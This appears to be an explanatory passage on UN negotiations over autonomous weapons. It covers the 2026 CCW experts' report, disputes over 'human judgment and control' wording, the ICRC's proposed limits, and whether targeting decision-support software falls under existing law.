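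The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained at the meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but welcomes its affirmation that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

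Some of the bargaining was over word order. The December draft required "human judgement and control", while in September the chair and Türkiye's delegate used the phrase "control and human judgment". The second wording makes it easier to argue that the control need not be human. Türkiye also stated for the record that neither term creates a legal standard beyond existing law or requires constant human control over a weapon.

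In November, the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that when the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

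The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with stricter limits than the experts agreed on. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon, whereas a tank seldom changes its use. The proposed limits don't cover a decision support system (DSS) that recommends buildings as targets, although the same reasoning applies to it.

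Dorsey cites an article on the ICRC's law blog which argues that decision support systems can provide valuable information but should never replace human judgment in decisions the law requires. By that standard, an army may use such a system as long as a person actually makes the decision.

| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Yes, through treaty or custom | Yes, because they cover every attack |
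| War crimes under the ICC statute | Yes, for people within the court's jurisdiction | Yes, if a person had the required intent or knowledge |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system, it seems |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN experts' 2026 text | No | No |
| ICRC's proposed treaty limits | No | No |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires the states that are party to it to review, before use, whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break the law. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers targeting software. If it does, reviewers could ask to see a DSS's error rate, its training data and the time its operators will have for each file, and could refuse approval while the system is still easy to change.

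The CCW talks could in principle take up DSS by 2028, but they would have to reopen a description of autonomous weapons that took the experts three years to agree on, and any single party could block the change. The UN General Assembly has a wider remit. Dorsey mentions its December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, under which the Secretary-General invited submissions. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, so Russia or the United States couldn't block one alone, but they wouldn't have to follow it.
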